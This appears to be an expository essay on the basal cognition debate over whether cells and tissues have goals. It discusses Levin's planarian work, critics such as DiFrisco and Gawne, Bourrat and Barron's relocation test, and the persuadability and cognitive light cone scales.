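# Do Cells and Tissues Really Have Goals? The Basal Cognition Debate and Its Critics

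## What it means to say that a cell has a goal

Basal cognition is a research program that looks for memory, learning, decision-making and goals in organisms and tissues without nervous systems. Some biologists and philosophers in the field say that a single cell or a patch of tissue can pursue a goal. Critics answer that this is either a colorful way of describing mechanisms that evolved by natural selection or a claim that no observation could refute.

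Regeneration in planarians, which are small flatworms, illustrates the disagreement. Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* explains that if you cut a planarian in half, the head half grows a new tail and the tail half grows a new head. After a week there are two healthy worms. A fragment from the middle of the body grows both a head and a tail at the correct ends, then stops growing.

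Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University and the most prominent advocate of cellular goals, uses goal language to describe how a planarian fragment regrows into a whole worm. In *Cognition all the way down* (Challenger, 2023), an interview with Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Levin asked of the fragment, "how does it know to stop growing?" He said that to know when to stop, you have to know what a correct planarian looks like. On this account, the fragment's cells hold some description of the finished worm, compare their present shape with it, build whatever is missing, and stop when the two match.

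A molecular biologist can describe the same week without referring to knowledge. The cut triggers chemical signals around the wound. Stem cells, which planarians have throughout most of the body, divide, and their offspring gather at the cut. A wound facing the front of the animal switches on different genes from one facing the back, so head tissue forms at one and tail tissue at the other. The new tissue releases its own signals, and the balance of signals along the body returns to roughly what it was before the cut. The conditions that drove growth have then ended, so the extra cell division dies away.

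Both camps accept the mechanical description of a cell. Levin writes in Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions* that "it's always physics underneath". The camps disagree about whether saying that the cell has a goal adds anything true, and whether it adds anything useful. A person can answer yes to one question and no to the other.

Levin's version draws on the electrical biology of cells. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane because pumps and channels in the membrane keep different amounts of charged atoms (ions) on the two sides. Opening or closing a channel changes the voltage. Gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of neighboring cells, allow a change in one cell to spread to others. Many cells joined in this way form an electrical network that can hold a stable pattern of voltages that no single cell contains. In a planarian, for example, the head and tail ends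 differ in voltage.

### What the program covers

Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, trace the term "basal cognition" to a 2018 workshop in Austria, but they date the work itself to 1683, when Leeuwenhoek put scrapings from his own teeth under a lens. In the founding statement, *Reframing cognition*, Lyon, Keijzer, Levin and colleagues (2021) want the cognitive sciences to follow the rest of biology and study a function in simple, early-branching organisms to understand it in complicated ones. They divide cognition into capacities that researchers can study more or less separately: sensing, memory, learning, decision-making, communication, and valence, meaning that an organism treats some things as good for it and others as bad. The program covers bacteria, single-celled organisms with nuclei, plants, and animals, including some animals with nervous systems.

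Lyon and Cheng call basal cognition "a method, not a kind of cognition", but they also endorse a broad definition of cognition from the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, which includes all the processes of acquiring, storing and using information from the environment. The gut bacterium *E. coli* meets this definition. It senses the chemicals around it, compares their level with the level a moment before, which requires at least a short memory, and adjusts its movement accordingly. By this standard all living things have cognition, and Lyon and Cheng admit that other scientists may not adopt so broad a usage.

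A researcher could accept all of that and still doubt that tissue has goals. In their essay *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) go further and invite biologists to understand cells, tissues and organisms as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)". They think biologists' caution about such language has become too restrictive. They compare it to behaviorism, whose psychologists would not speak of their subjects' beliefs and desires, and point out that engineers have had a workable science of purposeful mechanisms since the 1940s.

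The program does not include the claim that cells are conscious. Levin and Dennett were careful to say so, as SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) noted at the time. On a Tufts University page, Levin describes the work there as mostly about outward behavior. He is not entirely consistent, because he also says on that page that "each subunit has its own experience", which sounds like a claim about consciousness and which no experiment on flatworms could support. The argument about goals does not depend on that claim.

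### Setpoints, feedback and purpose

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 detects the three-degree gap and runs the heater until the gap closes. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heater comes back on. The 20 degrees is the setpoint, the value that a feedback system corrects toward. If *s* is the setpoint and *x* the measured temperature, the device acts to reduce the error, *s* − *x*. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the deviation that triggered it.

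Levin defines an agent as a system that takes measurements, compares them with a setpoint and tries to minimize the error. This definition includes thermostats. A thermostat's setpoint is the position of a dial, and turning it makes the same heater and wiring hold a different temperature. Levin thinks tissues also have physical setpoints that can be changed in this way. He uses "target morphology" for the anatomical pattern at which growth and remodeling stop. In the planarian, he thinks the voltage pattern plays the role of the dial, since drugs that alter it can lead fragments of genetically ordinary worms to grow two heads.

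Feedback also answers an old objection to teleology. Teleology means explaining something by the end it serves, and in the strong sense it means that the system really has that end. Early modern philosophers distrusted it. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* quotes Spinoza's complaint that the doctrine of final causes treats an effect as if it were a cause. A worm that does not exist yet cannot direct its own construction. A thermostat avoids this problem because the current dial setting directs the heating, so the future warm room does not have to cause anything.

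Many biologists preferred the term "teleonomy," which Colin Pittendrigh coined in 1958 for behavior that looks goal-directed. Biologists may describe such behavior in goal language while expecting mechanism and natural selection to explain it. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, doubt that anyone needs the term today, because "teleology" can name either a kind of explanation or the phenomenon to be explained. A biologist can agree that planarian fragments reliably regrow into whole worms without agreeing that a goal explains it. Dresow and Love add that Darwinian explanations are also teleological in form, since a trait exists because of what earlier instances of it did. Planarians have their machinery for regrowth because ancestors that regrew left more descendants. That explains the machinery's origin but leaves open whether it contains anything like a dial that sets a goal.

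### Three readings of "this tissue has a goal"

On the literal reading, having a goal is a property of the tissue, like its voltage, whether or not a biologist ever observes it. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (2017) takes this view. It defines a goal as the situation toward which an agent's action leads, and says that physiologists can test for goals by observing behavior and need not avoid the word "teleology". This view need not invoke anything supernatural. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) distinguish a weak teleology, which physics and chemistry could in principle fully explain, from a strong teleology, which only goals could explain, and they place the strong kind outside biology.

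Anyone who holds the literal reading of the flatworm owes an account of where the goal is. There should be some physical state that does the job of the dial and some process that compares the tissue with it. It would count against the reading if fragments stopped growing after a fixed time whatever they had built by then, or if changing the supposed dial made no difference to the result. A subtler failure is also possible. The voltage pattern might matter a great deal and yet be one more link in a chain of causes, with nothing measured against it. A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and most people would not say that the ball was trying to get there. (Levin would, just barely, and credits bowling balls with "the tiniest, most basic, nano-goals".)

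On the as-if reading, a tissue has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps someone predict, explain or control it. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* traces the idea back to Kant, and its best-known modern form is Dennett's, which distinguishes three stances a person can take toward a system. From the physical stance, you would predict the flatworm fragment's behavior by working out what its ions and molecules will do. From the design stance, you would assume that each part does what it is for, much as you can expect an alarm clock to ring without looking inside it. From the intentional stance, you would treat the fragment as an agent with information and aims, and expect it to do whatever serves those aims given that information. The intentional stance is justified by its usefulness. In the interview with Challenger, Dennett said that "in the end, we want to get to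 mechanism," and recommended asking what a system can tell apart and how an experimenter might trick it into a mistake, because the answers give a first sketch of the mechanism.

The as-if reading therefore fails wherever talk of goals doesn't help research, either because laboratories that never mention goals find the same things just as fast or because such talk misleads researchers. Bourrat and Barron give a past example of biologists being misled: they once took the worker honeybee's role to be serving the queen and raising her offspring, which hid how much workers collectively control her. Another drawback of the reading is that if someone came up with a theory of tissue voltage good enough to make talk of goals pointless, the tissue would stop having a goal although nothing in it had changed. Levin accepts this, and says that estimates of a system's intelligence are in the eye of the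 beholder.

Others think the goal is merely a metaphor. They expect that an explanation rewritten without goal words would be longer but would lose nothing else. According to Levin and Dennett, biologists usually take this view, treating talk of selfish genes and searching antibodies as a convenience for lectures. Refuting this view would require a discovery that goal language led to and that a mechanistic approach would probably have missed. That is hard to establish, since someone can nearly always supply the mechanism afterward. Levin's favorite candidate is the finding that many different ion channels produce the same anatomical change as long as the resulting voltage is right. An experimenter who thinks only about particular channels misses this pattern. The finding seems a good argument for measuring voltage, but a weaker one for calling the voltage a goal.

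The success of the as-if reading does not show that the literal one is true. Evolutionary biologists get excellent results by treating a gene as if it were trying to maximize its copies, but a gene removed from the genome cannot even maintain itself. Much of the confusion about cells comes from this gap between the two readings, and Levin himself uses both. On the Tufts University page, a goal exists whenever goal-based tools give engineers "good traction on the system", which is almost exactly the as-if reading. In the interview, the cells "internally represent the final anatomical outcome", which is hard to read as anything but a literal claim. Bourrat and Barron criticize the same ambiguity and are surprised that Dennett in particular co-wrote an essay that drifts toward the literal reading. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026), the most recent statement, emphasizes testability and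 new discoveries over linguistic categories, so it is closer to the as-if reading.

### The parties

Most others in the debate talk about whole organisms more than tissues. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) collected several of their positions. The biologist Sonia Sultan, with Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, defines agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating itself in response to conditions. She considers its existence a testable hypothesis that doesn't imply conscious desire. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell holds that all organisms can themselves be causes. The philosopher Álvaro Moreno emphasizes that organisms modify their surroundings as well as respond to them. Karl Friston, another neuroscientist, attributes agency to systems that predict the results of their behavior and work to reduce the mismatch between prediction and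 result. The philosopher Samir Okasha wants people to say whether they mean real or as-if agents, and suspects that "agency" is often a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different circumstances.

In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Gawne, the main critics, find no evidence that the agency perspective can advance experimental research. James DiFrisco accepts that organisms are goal-directed in the sense that evolution adapted them to achieve certain things, but rejects as untestable the further idea that they devise their own goals, except in subjects that can report their mental states. Why Evolution Is True's *The intellectual vacuity of attributing "agency" and "purpose" to organisms* (2024) argues more bluntly that injuries may have been common in the past, that animals whose genes let them compensate for injuries outcompeted the rest, and that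 there is nothing more to explain. Other critics object to the word "cognition". In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (2025), Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, who are cautiously sympathetic to the program, list critics who think that cognition requires a particular kind of mental representation, or that "learning" in a creature without neurons only superficially resembles real learning.

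The two sides disagree less about the mechanisms than their tone suggests. DiFrisco and Gawne say that complex feedback mechanisms, evolved by natural selection, explain the phenomena better than agency does. Levin defines an agent as a feedback loop with a setpoint. They could agree completely on how a thermostat works and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They ask whether a thing could survive and reproduce if it were moved to a random spot in its normal environment. Many cells could, but a piece of tissue generally could not unless a surgeon connected it to a blood supply, so they consider cells fair candidates for having goals and tissues poor ones. Planarian fragments are a difficult case for this view because they survive on their own and grow into whole worms. Bourrat and Barron mention the success of planarian grafts as an exception.

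## Arguments over when a goal may be ascribed

Almost everyone agrees that a dog digging for a bone has a goal and that a stone rolling downhill does not. A bacterium swimming toward sugar and a flatworm fragment growing a head are harder to classify because people disagree about what having a goal requires. Some say that a thing has a goal if it keeps reaching the same end despite disturbances. Others say it depends on the thing's evolutionary past, on how it keeps itself alive, or on whether something inside it represents the end. Different things have goals under each account, and many arguments about cells are disagreements over which account is right.

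### Four accounts of goal-directedness

The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by behavior. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains Nagel's two main conditions as persistence, which is returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is reaching the same end from different starting points. The human body, for example, keeps the water content of blood near 90 percent whether you have just drunk a liter of water or spent the afternoon sweating. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also meets both conditions, but Nagel did not want to count it as goal-directed. He therefore added a condition called orthogonality, which requires, roughly, that the disturbance and the correction be independent processes linked only by the way the system is built. A kidney could fail to respond to the state of the blood without breaking any law of physics,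 but a marble pushed up the side of a bowl has to roll back, because its position on the slope produces the force that returns it.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, treat persistence and plasticity as symptoms of goal-directedness and look for the cause outside the system, in what they call a field. A field is a physical structure larger than the thing it guides, and it acts on that thing wherever the thing is. For example, a bacterium swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and its runs get longer when food concentration is rising. Without this gradient, the bacterium would have no internal means of locating the food. Babcock and McShea take their notion of a field from Levin, and it suits his flatworms, since the voltage pattern could be the field and each cell the thing it guides. But the theory is broad enough that they also describe gravity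 as a field that directs a billiard ball into a pocket. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) applies the theory to a dung beetle leaving a dung pile, and accepts that the beetle needs its eyes, nerves and muscles to do so.

The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if it has an endpoint at which it stops and an evolved genetic program encodes that endpoint. The program exists before the process starts, like the setting of a thermostat. Okasha objects that the genome responds too much to its surroundings to be a program that starts and steers development. An evolutionary account can do without the program and define an organism's goals as the outcomes that helped its ancestors reproduce. But what an organism responds to may not be what benefits it. Okasha's example is freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water as the light changes. They respond mainly to light,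 but selection probably favored the movement for a benefit linked to light, such as avoiding predators.

Álvaro Moreno and the philosopher Matteo Mossio base goals on what an organism is doing now. In a cell, the membrane keeps the enzymes together and the enzymes make the materials that repair the membrane. They call this "closure of constraints", which Fulda describes in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* as a network of parts that depend on one another and together keep the network in existence. The cell's goal is to keep going, and swimming toward food serves that goal. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also derive norms from self-maintenance. They treat particular goals as temporary attractors, states toward which the organism's sensing and movement settle.

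If chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, it would have no ancestors, so on the evolutionary account it would have no goals, even though it would swim toward sugar like any other bacterium. On Moreno and Mossio's account, it would have goals from the start. Their account has more trouble with animals that die from reproducing. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they become anemic, bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. They live longer if experimenters keep them away from females. Mating is about as clear a goal as an animal can have, but it does not help the male survive.

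Okasha leans toward the remaining account, on which some inner state represents the end. The system compares that state with its actual condition and acts on the difference. The representation need not be conscious. This account can explain behavior directed at a goal that can't be reached. A salmon can swim toward its home stream after the stream has dried up, when the stream can no longer guide it by feedback. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a strict test for goals in animals. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then use conditioning to make the food unattractive. The rat was pressing for the food if it now stops, and is acting from habit if it continues.

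Behavior can be misleading evidence that an organism represents a goal. The hunting spider *Portia* takes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way, and looks as if it has planned a route. Experiments showed that it decides where to turn from moment to moment, according to the horizontal lines in its field of view. Levin's claim that cells represent the finished anatomy therefore needs evidence about what is inside the tissue, not only about how it regrows. Okasha is unsure whether the idea of representation applies to development. If it doesn't, he thinks that "goal-directed" may be a name for processes with little in common except the impression they make on people. In that case, understanding how a salmon finds its stream would not help explain how a salamander regrows a leg.

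### Adaptation or mental representation

James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and Richard Gawne think that talk of goals has only two legitimate bases, adaptation and mental representation. Their paper *Biological agency* disputes the idea that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Yeasts, ferns and mammals all behave in ways that promote survival and reproduction, and selection explains why. Humans can also adopt goals unrelated to reproduction, such as winning a game, but this takes a mind that can represent the goal. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that there is no third kind of goal-directedness for "agency" to name.

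Someone who believes in a third kind should be able to point to goals that selection would not have produced. DiFrisco and Gawne consider insects that seem to pursue a harmful end by laying their eggs on car hoods, apparently mistaking them for water. Selection produced a mechanism that used to lead the insects to water, but people then filled the landscape with shiny horizontal surfaces. DiFrisco and Gawne could similarly say that the two-headed flatworms in Levin's experiments form because a drug disrupts a mechanism that evolved to make one head.

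In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball says DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a theory that competes with mechanism and selection. Ball regards agency as a phenomenon that mechanism and selection produce. He compares it to photosynthesis, a word nobody rejects just because light absorption and electron transfer explain the whole process. He also gives the example of hunger. Hunger is an adaptation, but knowing this doesn't explain how a brain produces it or what an animal will do about it. Similarly, selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular hare turned left during a chase.

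Ball is right that where a capacity came from and how it works are different questions. DiFrisco and Gawne would agree, but they explain the origin by selection and the working by feedback mechanisms. It remains disputed whether a fox, a bacterium and a healing wound work in similar enough ways to justify a single term. "Photosynthesis" is a useful word because plants share much of the machinery, so a discovery in spinach usually holds for wheat. Okasha's salmon and salamander examples suggest that agency may not be like that. Ball hopes for a general theory, but in a 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine he concedes that none exists yet. Henry Potter, who works on the problem with Kevin Mitchell, told Ball that the way forward is to find measurable indicators for different dimensions of agency.

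Sonia Sultan, whose work with Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh was one of the critique's main targets, told Ball that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood it. She said there is nothing "supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" in her view, and that agency consists of the physical outcomes of natural processes. In her case, that answers the charge of mysticism, but not a narrower complaint about her definition of a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains "by making adaptive responses across a range of conditions." If "adaptive" means favored by past selection, the definition restates the evolutionary account. If it means good for the individual, the definition needs a way to measure that good, and the male *Antechinus* shows that human intuition is a poor guide.

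The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because selection concerns how the bacterium got its steering, while representation concerns how the steering works. A feedback mechanism with a setpoint can also explain how steering works, and it needs no mind. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that such mechanisms exist but decline to call them goals. In a later paper, McShea and Babcock reject any sharp division between systems that can intend things and those that cannot.

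DiFrisco and Gawne give an example closer to Levin's own work. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channel proteins, and those proteins in turn set the voltage. A property of the whole cell thus controls its parts, which some advocates of agency have said mechanistic explanations cannot account for. DiFrisco and Gawne consider this an ordinary mechanism, which physiologists worked out by changing one thing at a time, and they ask what anyone would gain by calling the voltage an agent. Levin can agree about the mechanism, but he still needs to answer that question.

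### Circularity and underdetermination

If a biologist infers a cell's goal from what the cell did, then uses that goal to explain what it did, the goal explains nothing. DiFrisco and Gawne ask whether a stem cell has the goal of becoming a specialized cell and, if it dies instead, whether death was its goal. Likewise, saying that a wound healed because the organism had the goal of healing it does not explain why other wounds fail to heal. They argue that a goal can explain something only if it is linked to some detectable feature of the system besides the outcome.

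Ball calls this a good point. He replies that a fox's goal is to catch the hare whether or not it succeeds, and that the decision-making circuits in its brain can be studied. He then extends the argument to phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and says that a phage pursues its target by simple feedback between sensing and movement. But phages cannot swim, and they drift until they bump into a bacterium. The mistake is unfortunate because DiFrisco and Gawne had warned that people readily see pursuit where there is none. They cite a 1944 animation by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers take two triangles and a circle to be chasing and helping one another. Ball answers that the viewers are right to detect purpose but attribute it to the shapes instead of the animators. A white blood cell hunting a bacterium, one of Fulda's examples, would have supported Ball's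 argument better.

Ball's argument from error correction is stronger. When a cell copies its DNA, it sometimes inserts the wrong chemical letter, and proofreading machinery cuts the letter out. Ball says that errors can exist only where there is a norm, so biologists who talk about error correction have already admitted goals. Here the standard is a physical object, the strand that the cell is copying, and a biologist can spot a mismatch before knowing whether the cell will repair it. That is the kind of independent feature DiFrisco and Gawne asked for. Having such a standard may still not amount to having a goal. A mismatched letter fits badly, which slows the copying enzyme and gives the cutting site time to act, and a skeptic can describe all of this without the word "error". Even so, the charge of circularity holds only against those who must infer the standard from the result, and Levin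 says that he can locate one in advance in the voltage pattern.

Even without circularity, the same behavior can fit many goals. DiFrisco and Gawne take this objection from Okasha and use it against Nagel's criteria of persistence and plasticity. Animals and plants reach death from every starting point, and after most disturbances they return to the path toward it. By Nagel's criteria, then, death is one of their goals. Contact with the ground may be another, since they also tend to end up touching it.

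Fulda's analysis could supply a reply. He treats the claim that a system does φ in order to reach ψ as two claims about what would have happened otherwise. If reaching ψ had required a different action φ*, the system would have done φ*. If its goal had been ψ* instead, it would have done whatever ψ* required. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle jumps left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had jumped right. An experimenter can test the first claim by changing the circumstances while keeping the goal fixed, and the second by doing the reverse.

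Death fails this test because an animal cured of an infection doesn't seek another way to die, and a bleeding animal's body resists by clotting and narrowing its blood vessels. A stone on a shelf doesn't work its way to the edge either. The objection therefore refutes persistence and plasticity as a definition of having a goal, at least without a further condition such as Nagel's orthogonality, but it does not refute accounts that rely on intervention. Intervention also helps in the plankton case. In nature, light and safety from predators go together, so observation alone can't show which one the plankton track. A researcher can separate the two with an artificial lamp.

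No experiment can remove all ambiguity about what a cell's goal is. A bacterium swims toward sugar, which gives it energy, which allows it to divide. *E. coli* also swims toward certain chemicals that it cannot digest, so it tracks the chemical rather than the nourishment. Its goal could be the chemical, the nourishment or the division. Okasha thinks that choosing one link in such a chain as "the" goal is partly a matter of convention. This makes the literal reading harder to defend, because several candidates may qualify equally well as the cell's goal.

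People who want to keep the concept of agency share part of the worry. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behavior. They argue that if an observer only has to name a preferred state, the concept no longer separates norms that a system generates from functions that somebody assigned to it. They reserve "goal-directed" for systems that act to stay viable, and "agent" for those that also adjust how they interact with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.

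DiFrisco and Gawne also object to the idea that an organism as a whole directs its own parts. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the whole without changing any part. An experimenter can move, squeeze or kill a yeast cell, but would learn little from this about what controls its division. A small cluster of brain cells largely runs a mammal's daily rhythm, even though the rhythm looks like something the whole animal does. Ball answers that such a cluster acts on behalf of the animal, because selection works on whole animals. That may be a good reason to say that the goal belongs to the animal, but it doesn't support the claim that the animal is a cause over and above its parts. Authors who accept mechanism would lose nothing by giving up that claim.

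### The argument from bird flight

Levin and others defend cellular agency partly by appealing to evolution. Humans descend from single cells by small steps, and no step looks like the one at which goals appeared. They conclude that agency comes in degrees and that cells have a little of it. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that bird flight also evolved gradually, yet it does not help to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly to a lesser degree. This gives an earlier trait the name of a later one without explaining how the later one arose. They add that people use the same reasoning to argue that elementary particles are slightly conscious.

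Ball agrees that it would be silly to call the first bacteria multicellular "in groups of 1." But he replies that multicellularity has a fairly clear definition, which bacteria don't meet, while many definitions of agency in the literature don't mention conscious deliberation. He says that people who insist on deliberation are winning the argument by definition.

The flight argument shows that gradual evolution doesn't prove a trait is graded, but it doesn't show that agency is ungraded. Eyesight is graded. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal tell light from dark, a cupped patch gives it some sense of direction, and an eye with a lens forms an image. We can call eyesight better or worse because there is something to measure at every stage. Someone who claims that cells have a little agency needs to say what is being measured. Levin proposes scales based on how best to control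 a system and on how large a goal it can pursue, and the case for a continuum of agency depends on how good those measurements are.

The scale also needs a lower limit. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, *E. coli* switches on a set of genes for digesting lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to call this "multistability" rather than a decision, meaning that the system has more than one attractor and can move between them. Certain chemical mixtures and heated layers of fluid also switch between stable patterns, and DiFrisco and Gawne see no principled way to credit the bacterium with decisions while denying them to the fluid. Moreno and Mossio could answer that the bacterium's switch, unlike the fluid's, helps keep it alive. Someone whose definition mentions only flexible switching between states could not give this answer.

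### Bourrat and Barron's relocation test

Bourrat and Barron ask which systems are candidates for having goals, since trying to settle which ones really have them leads to an endless argument about representation. Their test is to move an entity to a random spot in its biologically normal environment, meaning the conditions and interactions it routinely meets. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there for a time, it is a candidate. If it can do so only after someone puts it back in one particular position, any goal belongs to the larger thing it is part of.

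| Entity | After the move | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell does not copy it unless it lands near a site where DNA copying can start | No |
| Human chromosome | It carries its own starting sites, so the cell can copy it inside the nucleus but not outside | Only within the nucleus |
| Cell | Many types survive for a time and some divide; long motor neurons do not | Usually |
| Tissue | It dies unless it gets a new blood supply; very small grafts and flatworm grafts do better | Usually not |
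| Organ | It fails unless a surgeon reconnects its vessels and nerves | Usually not |
| Organism | It survives and reproduces | Usually |
| Insect colony | It carries on, as beekeepers find when they move hives | Often |

Cells pass because each has its own membrane, genome and repair machinery, and takes in what it needs through its own surface. Most tissues fail because, although their cells could do the same, they are packed too thickly for oxygen to reach the middle without blood vessels. Bourrat and Barron therefore make exceptions for very small grafts and for small animals that depend less on blood vessels. This dependence on thickness also makes the result look a little accidental, since a thin slice of tissue might pass where a thick slice of the same tissue fails, and it is hard to believe that the thin slice is more likely to have a goal.

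Retrotransposons, which are DNA sequences that can copy themselves to other places in the genome, do better on this test than the human heart. Autonomous retrotransposons carry the instructions for the enzymes they need, so they pass within a cell. Others depend on enzymes from an autonomous one, so they pass only when one is present. Bourrat and Barron accept this result and conclude that a thing is a candidate only relative to an environment.

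The result depends heavily on how the environment is chosen. Organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells, can live for a long time in a dish. Bourrat and Barron say they still fail the test, because the relevant environment is the whole laboratory and an organoid placed at random in a laboratory would die. A human liver cell would die there too, yet they cite the growth of cells in culture as further evidence in the cells' favor. Isolated human cells and organoids both fail if the environment is the laboratory, and many of both would pass if it is the culture dish. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of environment is somewhat arbitrary and say they know of no general solution. Their verdict on cells inside the body is safer, because they can use the same environment for a cell and a piece of tissue.

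The requirement to reproduce is also a problem because it excludes mules, and nobody doubts that a mule can try to reach a bucket of oats. At one point Bourrat and Barron ask for reproduction only "where applicable", which would allow mules to have goals. But they don't say when the requirement applies, and without a rule for that, a tissue's failure to reproduce can't count against its having goals.

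Self-maintenance is doubtful as a requirement too. A newborn baby left at a random spot in its normal environment would soon die, yet it turns its head to find the breast. Bourrat and Barron could count the baby's carers as part of its environment, but it would still need to be in somebody's arms, which is a fairly specific position. A flame passes the test, because it keeps burning and starts new fires when moved to another part of a dry forest. This is a minor problem, since Bourrat and Barron set nonliving things aside from the start and passing only makes something a candidate. The baby is a bigger problem, because the test is supposed to rule out whatever fails it.

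The test seems better suited to deciding whose goal it is. If a heart adjusts its beat to keep blood pressure steady, the animal benefits, so it makes sense to say that the goal is the animal's. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* sets a related condition, which he calls unity of purpose. Treating something as an agent works only if its traits serve a single overall aim, usually the fitness of an organism. Most tissues have no such aim of their own. But Levin's central claim about tissues is that they control their shape by measuring it against a setpoint and correcting it. A thing can do that kind of control without being able to live alone, as a thermostat does. Bourrat and Barron say that they consider only the goals of survival and reproduction. Their result therefore counts against describing a tissue as an agent with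 interests of its own, but leaves open whether it has an anatomical setpoint.

### Candidates and explanations

Bourrat and Barron separate the first question from a second, which is whether an explanation that mentions goals is useful. They call an explanation algorithmic if it describes the mechanism step by step, and teleonomic if it explains partly by citing a purpose. Either kind can apply to a candidate or to something that isn't one, which gives four combinations.

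| | Algorithmic explanation | Teleonomic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate for having a goal** | How a bacterium regulates its genes; how a plant responds to drought | A cheetah hunts in order to eat |
| **Not a candidate** | The steps of a biochemical pathway | The heart is for pumping blood; a gene "tries" to spread copies of itself |

An algorithmic explanation of the heart would fill a book covering fluid flow, muscle proteins and nerve signals. The teleonomic explanation, "The heart is for pumping blood", takes six words and is often enough. It also suggests what to look for, since anyone who suspects that a structure has a purpose can work out what else should be true of it and check. A teleonomic explanation can therefore be useful even when the thing it describes has no goals. But it can hide details that matter, as happened with worker bees and with early theories of group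 selection. It can also fail when conditions change, since a heart on a laboratory bench has no purpose. People may also come to take the explanation literally.

Bourrat and Barron think much of the confusion over goals in biology comes from moving between these four boxes without noticing. Levin's account of the flatworm can be read as an example. The claim that an experimenter will learn more by asking what shape the tissue is trying to build belongs at the bottom right, where a research result could support it without showing anything about what the tissue wants. The claim that the tissue is an agent with an agenda belongs at the top right and needs its own argument. Levin and Dennett had accused biologists of "teleophobia", an irrational fear of goal language. Bourrat and Barron reply that seeing goals in everything without making that further argument, which they call "teleophilia",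 does at least as much harm.

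## Persuadability and the cognitive light cone as tests

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) presents a framework, TAME, for testing experimentally how much agency a system has, regardless of what it is made of or how it arose. A bacterium that chemists built from scratch would therefore get the same rating as an identical natural one. TAME includes two scales of agency: persuadability, which ranks systems by how an experimenter can best control them, and the cognitive light cone, which ranks them by the size of the goals they can pursue.

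### Persuadability

A system's place on the persuadability scale depends on which tools work best for changing its behavior. Levin puts a mechanical clock at the bottom. If it runs slow, you have to open it and adjust its parts, so you need to know how they fit together. A thermostat comes next. You can make the house warmer by turning the dial to a higher setpoint, without knowing whether the heat comes from a gas boiler or a heat pump.

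Trained animals are higher on the persuadability scale. Experimenters have taught pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. No one is close to being able to do this by controlling the bird's neurons one at a time, but a trainer can do it with rewards and patience because the pigeon's brain adjusts its own connections in response. People are at the top because they can also be moved by argument. A doctor can persuade a smoker to quit by explaining the evidence, and the smoker then works out how to do it.

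The higher a system's rung, the less a controller has to know about its insides. Levin thinks it is a mistake to place a system too high or too low. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams doesn't help you control it, and you will never manage to control a pigeon if you treat it as a clock. He puts tissues at least on the thermostat's rung, because he thinks an experimenter can rewrite their voltage pattern and leave the cells to build whatever it specifies. He suspects that some cells, and even some networks of genes, can be trained, which would put them higher.

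However, the best tool depends on the task as well as the system. People respond to arguments, but a surgeon who needs a patient to lie still uses an anesthetic, and arguments don't lower a fever. If efficient control is the standard, a person belongs on several rungs at once. Levin could reply that a system's rating should be the highest rung on which any control works. That seems closer to what he means, but then efficiency no longer decides the rating.

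### The cognitive light cone

Levin introduced the cognitive light cone in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) as the boundary around the most distant events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. He borrowed the name from relativity, where a light cone separates the events that can affect an observer from those that can't. A tick has a tiny cone because it senses only what is next to it and remembers little. A dog remembers a good deal, but you can't get it to care about something that will happen two weeks from now or several miles away. Humans can work to shape what the planet will be like after they die.

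By 2022 Levin had changed the definition slightly. The distances now stood for the size of a system's goals, regardless of how far it could sense. This was an improvement, because a system can sense much farther than its goals extend. Dung beetles, for example, can steer by the Milky Way, but their goal is to move a ball of dung away from the pile.

Some round numbers illustrate how he would compare a bacterium with a regrowing limb. A swimming bacterium compares the concentration of food now with the concentration about three seconds ago, and travels perhaps 60 micrometers in that time. A salamander's limb might be two centimeters long and take two months to regrow. If the goal is the whole limb, it extends more than 300 times as far in space as the bacterium's goal and more than a million times as far in time.

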